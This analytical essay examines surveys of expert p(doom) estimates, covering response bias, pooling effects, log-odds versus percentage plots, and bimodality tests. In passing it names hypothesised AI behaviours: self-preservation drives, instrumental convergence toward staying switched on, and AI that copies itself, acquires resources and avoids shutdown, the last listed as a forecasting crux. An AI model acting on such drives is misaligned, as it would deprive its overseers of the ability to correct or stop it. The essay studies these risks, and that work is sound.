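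Nobody gave the tournament's experts or superforecasters the "1 in X" version. One employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought it would have affected them less than it affected the public, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker than the public's could still divide an estimate by several hundred.

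Researchers' date predictions depend on how the question is asked. In the 2016 round of the AI Impacts survey, some respondents gave the year by which an event would reach a certain probability, and others gave its probability by a certain year. The two formats are logically equivalent, but according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), respondents' answers differed on every prediction question. In 2023, researchers who gave years put the date by which they saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Asking about automating all occupations instead of all tasks made a larger difference, moving the 50% date from 2047 to 2116.

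Those inconsistencies are large, but far smaller than a factor of half a million. AI Impacts also has a good argument that researchers who write 5% don't mean one in a million. Someone who believed the risk was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be odd if they all meant tiny probabilities. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers, although they have presumably come across other rare events in that time.

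Katja Grace, who leads the survey, would not be surprised if many answers of 0% and 1% stood for tiny fractions of a percent. She points out that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean. But it would greatly change a log-odds plot, where replacing 1% with one in a million moves an answer from −4.6 to −13.8. A low cluster on that scale may therefore depend on how people round small numbers. Before relying on one, a summariser should check whether it still appears when all answers of 1% or less are counted as a single category. A new survey could test this by randomly asking half its respondents for percentages and the other half for odds.

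### People who refuse to give a number

Lists of individual estimates leave out anyone who won't give one. Journalists also have more reason to quote a researcher who says 90% than one who offers no estimate. A search of 392 podcast episodes, for instance, found estimates from about 10% to 99%, but the person who ran it later acknowledged that the episodes came from shows focused on AI safety. Sceptics rarely appear on these shows, and those who do tend to dispute the question instead of giving a number.

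The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, has called extinction "pretty unlikely" without giving a figure, though he thinks the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of COVID is fairly high. When the philosopher David Thorstad had to give a number in 2021, he put the risk by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. If others who refuse to give a number have similar views, their absence removes some of the lowest estimates. But some people who are very worried about AI dislike the question just as much and also refuse to answer it.

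Refusals can also create a gap in the middle of the estimates. For example, if 20 of 70 experts would say 5%, 30 would say 20% and 20 would say 60%, their opinions have a single peak at 20%. But if the people in the middle are the least sure of their figures and 25 of them decline to answer, the plot shows 20 people at 5%, five at 20% and 20 at 60%, which looks like two clusters. A summary should always state how many people declined to answer, so that readers can see that the missing estimates might fill the gap.

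Some people think nobody should use p(doom) at all. They share Yudkowsky's complaint that the same figure can hide very different expectations, and they also object that people use p(doom) to dismiss anyone whose number is too far from their own. Yudkowsky would instead ask people for the minimum policy that is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

His question has problems too. People would have to specify who adopts the policy and how it would be enforced, and several policies might work only in combination. Since no policy guarantees survival, they would also have to say how much risk is acceptable, which requires a probability. Researchers choosing what to work on need at least a rough idea of how likely an AI takeover is in different circumstances. Numbers also let others check whether a person's beliefs are consistent.

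Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyse the question carefully before they answer, and would rather see funding for research into each risk. AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but replies that governments have to act on guesses about the future anyway. It adds that the answers refuted a common belief that nobody working in AI worries about extinction.

All these objections apply more strongly to using a bare number to describe one person's thinking than to counting how many people give each answer to one precisely worded question.

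### Who answers surveys

Surveys of researchers at least start from a defined population, but only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 responded, and about 10% did in 2024. AI Impacts says these rates are normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A survey with a normal response rate can still be biased if the people who respond think differently from those who don't.

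The more important part of AI Impacts' reply addresses whether the subject of extinction affected who took part. It wrote to researchers individually, offered them $50, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Extinction first came up on the third page of the survey. If the subject put people off, many should have left at that point or later, but about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. AI Impacts also calculated the median for the worst case, in which the people who left or skipped the question were always the least worried, and it was still 5%.

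That calculation works because so few people dropped out. It would not narrow down the true median if applied to the 85% who never responded, because a group that large could move it almost anywhere.

AI Impacts has only indirect evidence about these people. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest. Among those who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median was also 5%. So heavy participation by worried specialists does not explain the overall median.

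This defence is weaker for the shape of the distribution. Researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave somewhat higher figures, and AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers were probably more likely to respond. Extra answers of 50% or 80% from them would enlarge a high cluster even if the median stayed at 5%. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, so a balanced sample might have slightly fewer answers at either end. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often, but their median estimates were higher.

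Some critics are missing too. Dietterich declined after reading the questions, and Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She told Scientific American that respondents were more likely to be junior researchers and people keen to be heard. She also said AI Impacts had not invited researchers from the main conferences on AI ethics. AI Impacts knows of only a few people who declined because of their opinions. In 2024 it gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't responded. Two of the twelve who used it objected to the consequences they expected from this kind of research, but twelve self-selected replies from many thousands of non-respondents are too few to show how many critics stayed away.

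Self-selection is much easier to see in the survey at Harvard in March 2026. About 180 people came to a talk by Nate Soares based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of these, 129 filled in the survey before he spoke and 113 afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote with the event's moderator, analyses the 89 who did both. Their median estimate was 50% before the event and 70% after it, compared with 5% for AI researchers in 2023.

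Most of that gap existed before Soares spoke. The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with that title, and only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. The question's assumption of "unimpeded" AI development may also have raised their answers.

The rise in the median from 50% to 70% makes the change look larger than it was, because the two figures are the midpoints of neighbouring answer ranges, "40–60%" and "60–80%". Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 left them unchanged, and the mean rose by only 6.4 points, to 56.9%. Some respondents may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

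Anyone summarising a sample should find out how many people had the chance to answer, how many did, and what they knew about the subject when they decided whether to answer. Without this information, the sample can show that certain views exist but not how common they are.

### Clusters that come from merging samples

Pooling samples is the easiest way to produce two clusters. Suppose someone collects estimates from AI researchers at a general conference and from specialists at an AI safety meeting. The table gives invented figures for 100 people from each group, followed by three ways of combining them.

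| Estimate | 100 conference researchers | 100 safety specialists | 100 of each | 400 researchers, 100 specialists | 1,000 researchers, 100 specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 0 | 25 | 100 | 250 |
| 5% | 50 | 0 | 50 | 200 | 500 |
| 15% | 20 | 5 | 25 | 85 | 205 |
| 30% | 5 | 20 | 25 | 40 | 70 |
| 50% | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80% | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Mean | 7.3% | 51.8% | 29.5% | 16.2% | 11.3% |

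Each group's estimates have one peak. Pooling 100 people from each group gives two peaks of equal height. If the number of researchers rises to 400 while the other group stays at 100, the upper peak shrinks to a small bump, and with 1,000 researchers it disappears into a long tail. The mean falls from 29.5% with 100 researchers to 11.3% with 1,000, though nobody has changed their estimate. Both the mean and the number of clusters therefore depend on whom the compiler invites.

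Pooling two bell-shaped groups of the same size and spread produces two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. When two peaks do appear, the difference between the groups is real, but it is a mistake to read the heights of the peaks as the shares of "experts" who hold each view.

Real samples have the same problem. Leaving aside differences in wording and date, pooling the 1,321 answers to AI Impacts' general question in 2023 with the 59 from the Summit on Existential Security gives a mean of 17.0%, while averaging the two groups' means gives 25.2%. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but the summit answers get about 4% of the weight in the first and half in the second.

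*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed account of the 2022 tournament, reports that the superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed after four months of discussion, with neither group persuading the other much despite incentives to share their best arguments. A pooled plot of their estimates would make the superforecasters' view look three times as common, but only because the organisers recruited 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts.

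A compiler can guard against this by plotting each group separately before combining them. If each group has a single peak, the summary should say that the groups differ and give a figure for each. A compiler who still combines them should weight each group by its share of the field, or report results for several different weightings. Two peaks would be better evidence that expert opinion is split if one organiser had recruited everyone in the same way and asked them the same question. Even then, the sample could include two professions that should have been plotted separately.

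## Testing whether the estimates form two clusters

Once a summariser has estimates that come from one group and answer the same question, there are five steps to checking whether they form two clusters:

1. Plot the estimates twice, once as probabilities and once as log-odds.
2. Decide how to treat answers of exactly 0% or 100%, and check how much people rounded.
3. Test whether a distribution with one peak could have produced the data.
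4. Fit one bell curve to the data, then two, and compare the results.
5. Count the people whose answers are near the mean.

The plots come first because the same estimates can have one peak on one scale and two on the other.

### How a change of scale can create a second peak

The height of a distribution curve shows how many answers fall within each unit of the scale, so it depends on the size of the unit. One unit of log-odds covers about 25 percentage points near 50%, but only about one point near 1%. Answers that are spread out in log-odds can therefore bunch near 0% and 100% on a percentage plot.

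Write x for the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A small change dx in the log-odds changes the probability by p(1 − p)dx, so the density in probability is the density in log-odds divided by p(1 − p). Now suppose that a group's log-odds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and variance s². Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the density in probability is

−(x − m)² / (2s²) − ln p − ln(1 − p)

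At a peak or a trough, the slope of this expression is zero. Its slope with respect to x is −(x − m)/s² + 2p − 1, and 2p − 1 equals tanh(x/2), an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Peaks and troughs therefore occur where

x − m = s² tanh(x/2)

If m = 0, the median is 50%. The left side of the equation is then a straight line through zero with slope 1, and the right side is a curve through zero with slope s²/2 at that point. If s² is 2 or less, the line and curve meet only at zero, and the percentage plot has one peak at 50%. If s² is more than 2, they also meet once on each side of zero, and the plot has a trough at 50% with a peak on each side. A group with a median of 50% whose log-odds form a single bell curve will therefore look polarised on a percentage plot when the standard deviation s exceeds about 1.41.

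With m = −3 the median is 4.7%, close to the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. The result again depends on s:

- If s = 2, about two-thirds of the group answer between 0.7% and 27%. The percentage plot has one peak, at about 0.09%.
- If s = 3, about two-thirds answer between 0.2% and 50%. The percentage plot has a peak very close to zero and another near 99.7%, with a trough at about 72%.

The second peak appears once s passes about 2.55 and is still small at s = 3. At that value, a histogram with bars ten percentage points wide would have 61% of the group in the lowest bar, about 3% in each bar from 50% to 90%, and 4% in the top bar. The top bar is the tail of a single bell curve, though a reader could easily mistake it for a small, separate camp of people who are nearly certain of catastrophe.

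A percentage plot can also hide clusters near zero, such as one at 0.001% and another at 1%.

Log-odds suit questions about how people weigh evidence. If evidence is k times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when it isn't, then by Bayes' rule it multiplies a person's odds of catastrophe by k, which adds ln k to their log-odds. Someone whose estimate is 1% would need evidence with k = 396 to reach 80%. Percentages suit questions about expected harm, because a rise from 1% to 2% adds as much expected harm as a rise from 50% to 51%.

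The number of people who answered between 10% and 25% is the same on both scales, and a range with no answers is empty on both. Finding that nobody answered between 10% and 60% is therefore stronger evidence of two clusters than seeing two peaks in a plot, which can depend on the scale.

### Zeros and round numbers

An answer of 0% has log-odds of minus infinity, so it can't appear on a log-odds plot unless the analyst gives it some other value. Kauk plots probabilities on a logarithmic axis and puts every answer of 0.1% or less, including zero, at the bottom. This keeps the chart readable, but answers of one in a thousand, one in a million and zero all appear at the same point, so a pile of answers there isn't necessarily a cluster.

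For one chart of the 2022 tournament, the analyst plotted the superforecasters' zeros at one in a quadrillion, which is log-odds of −34.5. Zeros plotted there look like a separate group far below everyone else, but the analyst chose the size of the gap. It is safer to show the zeros in a separate bar and run the tests both with and without them.

Winsorising, which replaces the most extreme answers with less extreme ones, also makes the result depend on the cut-off. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tried it on AI researchers' forecasts of when machines will be able to do all human work. Many of the probabilities were 0% or 100%, so he had to winsorise them before he could calculate a geometric mean of odds. He considered the choice of cut-off too subjective, and its effect too large, to use the method for a headline result. Winsorising is also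 a problem when looking for clusters, because it moves every answer beyond the cut-off to the same value, which can create a peak.

Rounding causes a similar problem in the rest of the range. People favour answers such as 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, which in log-odds are −4.6, −2.9, −2.2, −1.4 and 0. Even if their opinions vary smoothly, a detailed plot will show a spike at each of these numbers with gaps in between. One remedy is to use bands wide enough to smooth out the spikes. Another is to replace each answer with a random value from the range that would plausibly round to it, and repeat the test many times. If the result keeps changing, the data are too coarse to show whether there are two clusters.

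The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that some people say 50% to mean they don't know, as in the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty". A spike at 50% may therefore include both people who think catastrophe is as likely as not and people who have no estimate. A survey could separate the two groups only by asking a follow-up question.

### Tests for a second peak

Hartigan's dip test uses the cumulative curve, which shows the share of experts whose estimate was at or below each value. The dip is the largest vertical distance between this curve and the closest curve for a distribution with one peak. The test then draws many random samples of the same size from a flat distribution, which is about the hardest one-peaked shape to tell apart from two peaks. If very few of these samples have a dip as large as the dip in the experts' estimates, a single peak is a poor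 explanation of the data.

In the example panel of six experts at 1% and four at 80%, the cumulative curve jumps to 60% at 1% and to 100% at 80%. The cumulative curve of a one-peaked distribution can jump only at its peak. If that peak is at 1%, the one-peaked curve must rise gradually through the panel's 40-point jump at 80%, so its closest fit is off by 20 points on either side of the jump. The dip is therefore 0.20, close to the maximum of 0.25 for two equal spikes.

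But six experts at 5% and four at 10% would also have a dip of 0.20. With only two distinct answers, the dip depends on how many people gave each one, not on how far apart the answers are. Rounding alone can therefore produce a large dip, so a summariser should spread out answers heaped on round numbers before applying the test.

Silverman's test replaces each answer with a small bell curve and adds the curves together. Wider curves blur the data more and leave fewer peaks. The test finds the smallest width that leaves one peak, then draws new samples from the blurred distribution and checks how often they need wider curves to leave one peak. If they rarely do, the data probably have more than one peak. For the example panel, the bell curves need a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points before the two peaks merge. For experts at 5% and 10%, about two points would be enough. The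 width therefore reflects how far apart the peaks are, which the dip does not measure.

The bimodality coefficient needs only two numbers, the skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and the kurtosis (how much its extreme values contribute to its spread):

bimodality coefficient = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

A flat distribution scores 5/9, or about 0.56, and people often treat a higher score as a sign of two peaks. The example panel scores 1, the maximum. But skewness raises the score even when a distribution has only one peak. The exponential distribution, which starts at its highest point and falls steadily, also scores 5/9. Estimates of AI catastrophe are usually very skewed, because most are low and a few are very high, so this coefficient is a poor choice for them.

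All three tests can give different results for percentages and log-odds. They also have little power with small samples, so a test on 30 people that finds no second peak doesn't show that there is only one.

### Fitting one bell curve and two

Another approach is to test whether two overlapping bell curves fit the log-odds better than one. Expectation-maximisation, the usual method for fitting the curves, starts with a guess at each curve's centre, spread and weight, then repeats two calculations.

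The method first works out how likely each person is to belong to each curve. Suppose the current guess has two curves of equal weight, centred on log-odds of −4 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who answered 10%, which is log-odds of −2.2, then has a 97% probability of belonging to the low curve, and someone who answered 20% has a 36% probability. The method then recalculates each curve's centre, spread and weight, counting each person in proportion to these probabilities. The person who answered 20% counts as 0.36 of a person in the low curve and 0.64 in the high curve. It repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

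The final answer can depend on the starting guesses, so an analyst should try several. A worse problem arises when many people give the same estimate, such as exactly 10%. A curve can then keep narrowing around that number, which raises the measured quality of the fit without limit. Setting a minimum width for each curve prevents this.

Two curves always fit at least as well as one because they have more numbers to adjust. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, includes a penalty for this:

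BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here n is the number of people, k is the number of adjustable quantities, and L is the probability density of the data under the fitted model. A lower BIC is better. One bell curve has two adjustable quantities and two curves have five, so the second curve adds 3 ln n to the penalty. For a sample of 59 people, this adds 12.2, so two curves have the lower BIC only if the data are more than about 450 times as probable under two curves as under one. For 1,321 people, it adds 21.6.

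A two-curve model often has a better BIC than a one-curve model even when the data form a single lopsided peak, because one symmetrical bell curve can't match that shape. The analyst therefore also has to check whether the fitted curves are far enough apart to form two peaks.

The sum of two bell curves with equal weight and spread has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. This is because a bell curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its centre and upwards further out. The sum dips halfway between the centres only if both curves bend upwards there, so each centre must be more than one standard deviation away. Curves centred on log-odds of −3 and −1 (4.7% and 27%) with standard deviations of 1.2 therefore merge into a single peak. Unequal groups need a wider gap, about 3.3 standard deviations if 90% of people belong to one group and 10%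 to the other.

### AI researchers

The 1,321 answers to the general question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had, as Kauk reports, a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 points. We can compare them with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves that runs from 0% to 100% and has a density proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The mean and standard deviation determine a and b. The sum of a and b is 0.162 × 0.838 / 0.23² − 1, or about 1.57. Multiplying this sum by the mean gives a = 0.25, which leaves b = 1.31. The curve climbs towards 0% because a is less than 1 and falls to zero at 100% because b is more than 1, so it has a single peak at 0% and a long tail.

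This curve also comes close to two published figures that were not used in the calculation. Its median is about 4.5%, compared with 5% in the survey, and it puts about 5% of answers above 70%, which is where the middle 90% of the survey's answers ends. A curve with one peak can therefore account for all four figures.

That doesn't rule out two peaks, because distributions with very different shapes can have the same mean and standard deviation. If 81% of researchers said 5% and 19% said 64%, the mean would still be 16.2%, the standard deviation 23 points and the median 5%, but there would be two clusters with nobody in between. The bimodality coefficient is also a weak test, because the beta curve scores 0.76, well above the usual threshold, even though it has only one peak.

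On a log-odds plot, the same beta curve peaks at its mean, a/(a + b), which is 16.2%. A reader would conclude from the percentage plot that opinion is concentrated near zero, but from the log-odds plot that it is concentrated around the mean.

A bell curve in log-odds with the survey's median and upper limit of 70% would have a standard deviation of about 2.3. With the same median, a second peak near 100% appears on the percentage plot once the standard deviation reaches about 2.5. Because these values are so close, a slight bump in the top bar of a histogram would be weak evidence of a separate cluster.

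The researchers' anonymised answers are public on the Open Science Framework, an online data repository, so anyone can run the full procedure. Kauk's statistical test compares the spread of the researchers' answers with the spread of the language models' answers, but doesn't test for two peaks.

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Hanania reports that answers to the December 2024 survey divide into quarters at 1%, 10% and 25%. All three are popular round numbers, so the boundaries are approximate.

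| Answers | Share of researchers | Share per percentage point | Share per unit of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1% | about 25% | 25% | no fixed width |
| 1–10% | about 25% | 2.8% | 10% |
| 10–25% | about 25% | 1.7% | 23% |
| 25–100% | about 25% | 0.3% | no fixed width |

On the percentage scale, answers become steadily less dense as the estimates rise, as they would with one peak near zero and a long tail. On the log-odds scale, they are more than twice as dense between 10% and 25% as between 1% and 10%. The top quarter of answers is less dense than the 10% to 25% band, because it could match that density only if all its answers were between 25% and 50%, and some were as high as 100%. Neither column shows a gap in the middle, but the top band, from 25% to 100%, is wide enough to contain a small peak at 50% or 80%.

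The pooled figures in Portfolio also put about a quarter of researchers in the 10–25% band, which contains the mean of 18.2%. About three-quarters answered outside that band, but this doesn't by itself show that there are two clusters. A single bell curve centred on the mean would put 26% of people in the band if the standard deviation was still about 23 points. The real answers aren't bell-shaped, but the comparison shows that a wide spread alone can leave most people some distance from the mean.

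The band may still exaggerate how many people agree with the mean. It includes everyone who said exactly 10%, which is about eight points below the mean. A band from 13% to 23% would exclude them, and most of the people left in it would probably have said 15% or 20%.

The published figures for AI researchers therefore fit a single peak with a long upper tail, and the mean lies partway along that tail. The figures don't rule out a small second group among the higher answers.

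AI researchers do form two clusters on another question, which is when machines will be able to do every occupation. Adamczewski found that in the 2023 survey, one large group gave a probability near zero that this would happen by 2080 or 2100, and another gave a probability near 100%. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones. Most were nearly certain it would happen by 2500.

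These changes make sense if researchers expect full automation at very different times. Nearly everyone gives a low probability for an early deadline, and most give a high probability for a distant one. For deadlines in between, researchers who expect full automation soon give probabilities near 100%, while those who expect it centuries later give probabilities near zero. A wide range of expected dates can therefore produce two clusters even if researchers don't form two schools of thought.

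The question's wording mattered too. Adamczewski found no strong split for any year when the survey asked about automating every task instead of every occupation, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. He also took the probabilities from curves he fitted to each person's three answers, so few people had directly stated a figure for 2080 or 2100. These results are about timing and can't be used as estimates of catastrophe, but they show that a split among researchers can depend on the deadline and wording.

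### People who work on existential risk

The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security describe their 59 answers as skewed to the right, with a "secondary cluster" at 50% and above.

The top quarter of attendees gave answers of 50% or more, so high answers were not rare. However, the supposed cluster starts at 50%, a number that people favour when rounding and may use to mean "I don't know". It also covers half the scale, and answers spread thinly from 50% to 95% would form a tail rather than a peak.

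Chance could easily produce a small bump in a sample of this size. If two neighbouring histogram bars should each contain four people on average, the difference between them has a standard deviation of nearly three people, so a bar of six next to a bar of three would be unremarkable.

The sample also has no gap in the middle. Half the attendees answered between 14% and 50%, a range that includes the mean of 34.1%. The estimates are best read as having one main peak at 20–29% and a heavy upper tail. There may be a second group, but confirming it would require a larger sample.

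### The tournament on a logarithmic scale

In the 2022 tournament, the highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero.

The combined answers of superforecasters and experts show how such a wide range can create a second peak. Without the seven zeros, the middle 90% of those answers ran from about one in a million to 37%. A single bell curve in log-odds with the same middle 90% would have a standard deviation of about 4. That is well above the threshold, about 3.4 in this case, at which a second peak appears near 100% when the curve is plotted in percentages. A few near-certain answers would therefore not be grounds for concluding that the tournament contained a separate camp of pessimists.

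The 29 AI experts' estimates were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale from about one in a thousand to near certainty, apart from two that were far lower. Hanania describes a 2022 chart of expert estimates of extinction by 2100 in much the same way.

If estimates were spread evenly from 0.1% to 100% on that scale, their median would be 3.2%, close to the experts' actual median of 3%. Their mean would be 14.5%, but only a tenth of them would fall between 10% and 20%. So most experts' estimates can be far from the mean even when there are no clusters.

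An ordinary logarithmic scale spreads out low probabilities but squeezes high ones together. On an axis from 0.1% to 100%, probabilities above 50% take up only the last tenth. Groups at 60% and 99% would therefore appear close together, although their log-odds are 0.4 and 4.6. An analyst needs a log-odds plot to check for a cluster among the pessimists. But if the 29 experts were spread evenly along the logarithmic axis, only about three would be above 50%, too few to form a convincing second peak on any scale.

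### Lists of well-known individuals

The individuals' figures come closest to forming two clusters. Ten of the people discussed earlier gave or endorsed a usable figure in 2025 or 2026, excluding wide ranges and Marcus Williams' estimate, which assumes no regulation or slowdown. Four were at about 10% or below (Geoffrey Hinton, Evan Hubinger, Neel Nanda and the founder of 15.ai), although Hubinger said "more than" 10% and Nanda "at least" 10%. Four were at 70% or above (Zvi Mowshowitz, Daniel Kokotajlo, David Duvenaud and Max Tegmark). Only Dario Amodei, at 25%, and Geoffrey Irving, at about 50%, were in between.

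Hinton's and Hubinger's figures are for extinction within a decade, while the four high figures are general p(doom) estimates with no stated deadline. A longer deadline could raise those first two figures but not lower them, so the gap between the groups may be partly due to the difference in questions.

A dip test on these ten figures would have no clear meaning, because they aren't a random sample of any population.

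## Why some experts give very low figures and others very high ones

Two experts who put the risk at 1% and 80% may agree on how AI could cause a catastrophe but assign different probabilities. Their estimates would then lie on one continuum, and any boundary between a low cluster and a high one would be arbitrary. But their ideas of how a catastrophe could happen may differ so much that evidence that would alarm one means little to the other. The clusters would then be real, even if a few experts gave estimates in between.

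### Two groups of beliefs

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to look for such pictures. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the research.

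Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field took the statements from common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, then looked at which answers went together. Three statements formed a group that Field calls "AI as a controllable tool":

- Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives.
- Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated.
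- We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly.

Two other statements formed the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" group: that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, and that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People with "tool" beliefs also tended to want advanced AI sooner. Those who wanted advanced AI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about turning AIs off, while those who thought nobody should ever build it averaged 1.8.

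Field concludes that experts hold two distinct worldviews, but the analysis grouped statements, not people. Suppose experts' concern about AI followed a single bell curve, and each answer reflected a person's level of concern plus some noise. The more concerned experts would tend to agree with both "agent" statements and the less concerned with all three "tool" statements. The analysis would then produce the same two groups of statements, even though the experts formed only one group.

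Many respondents held a mixture of the two views. Of those surveyed, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements.

The spread of answers is not enough to tell whether the experts formed one group or two. The standard deviation for the "overstated" statement was 1.19. It would have been 2 if half the experts had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, and 1.41 if their answers had been spread evenly over the five options. The actual figure is therefore too low for an even split between the extremes, but it is consistent with either a milder split between "agree" and "disagree" or a single peak in the middle.

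Despite its title, the paper gives no p(doom) figures for the respondents, so it can't show whether "tool" believers say 1% and "agent" believers say 80%. It does show that opinions about control, AI goals and the seriousness of the risk tend to go together. Someone with the raw answers could group the respondents and count how many fit neither worldview.

### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

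Field also tested how well respondents knew the vocabulary of AI safety research. One term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. About 63% had at most heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.)

Respondents who knew the technical terms worried more. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with its premises.

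The link is weak, however. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. It also doesn't show whether the knowledge or the opinion came first. People who are already worried about AI have a reason to read about safety, and some of them choose to work in the field.

The safety researchers alone could produce most of this correlation. The group, about ten people at most, averaged 1.57 on the "overstated" statement, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. That difference implies a correlation of about −0.4 between doing safety work and calling the risks overstated. If doing safety work also has a correlation of 0.5 with knowing the term, which is plausible because the term comes from their field, the two would produce a correlation of −0.4 × 0.5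 = −0.2, nearly all of the one observed, even if knowing the term made no difference to anyone else.

Field's reading experiment tested more directly whether familiarity with AI risk arguments causes concern. Respondents rated the statements before and after reading a passage randomly assigned from a set of four. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. Concern rose slightly, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. However, a passage that takes less than five minutes to read is a weak test of what years of familiarity might do, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

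### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

A much longer exchange of arguments also changed few minds. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, usually with a neutral moderator. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, so the forecasts are now dated.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two subject experts, had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The concerned group consisted of safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to say more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of this group.

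Because participants were selected for their differing views, the gap between the groups isn't evidence that experts in general fall into two clusters. Even so, the groups' ranges nearly met. At the end, the sceptics' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, and the concerned participants' estimates ranged from 2.4% to 55%. On both the percentage and log-odds scales, the least worried member of the concerned group was closer to the most worried sceptic than to the middle of their own group.

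The definition of catastrophe covered only extinction, or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on an online forum and had one-to-one calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read recommended arguments for AI risk, and most attended question sessions with experts from organisations including DeepMind. In a final survey, each side listed the other's main arguments in much the same terms as the other side did.

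Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that lack of engagement or understanding doesn't explain the disagreement. It is a better test of Field's suggestion than a short passage, and it counts against unfamiliarity as the main reason for these sceptics' low figures. But some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument without appreciating how strong it is.

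The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap between them narrowed by about 20% when measured in percentage points, but by only 8% in log-odds. Even these figures overstate the effect of the debate, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had reacted to recent AI progress.

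Small changes in belief are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in them described some change in belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

#### Which questions divided the groups

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. For each candidate, they estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of existential catastrophe if the answer were "yes". The table shows group medians for some of these questions. Participants spent only about ten minutes on most of them, and about an hour on the one about self-copying AI.

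| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned | Chance of the event: sceptics | Catastrophe by 2100 if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe by 2100 if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
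| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |

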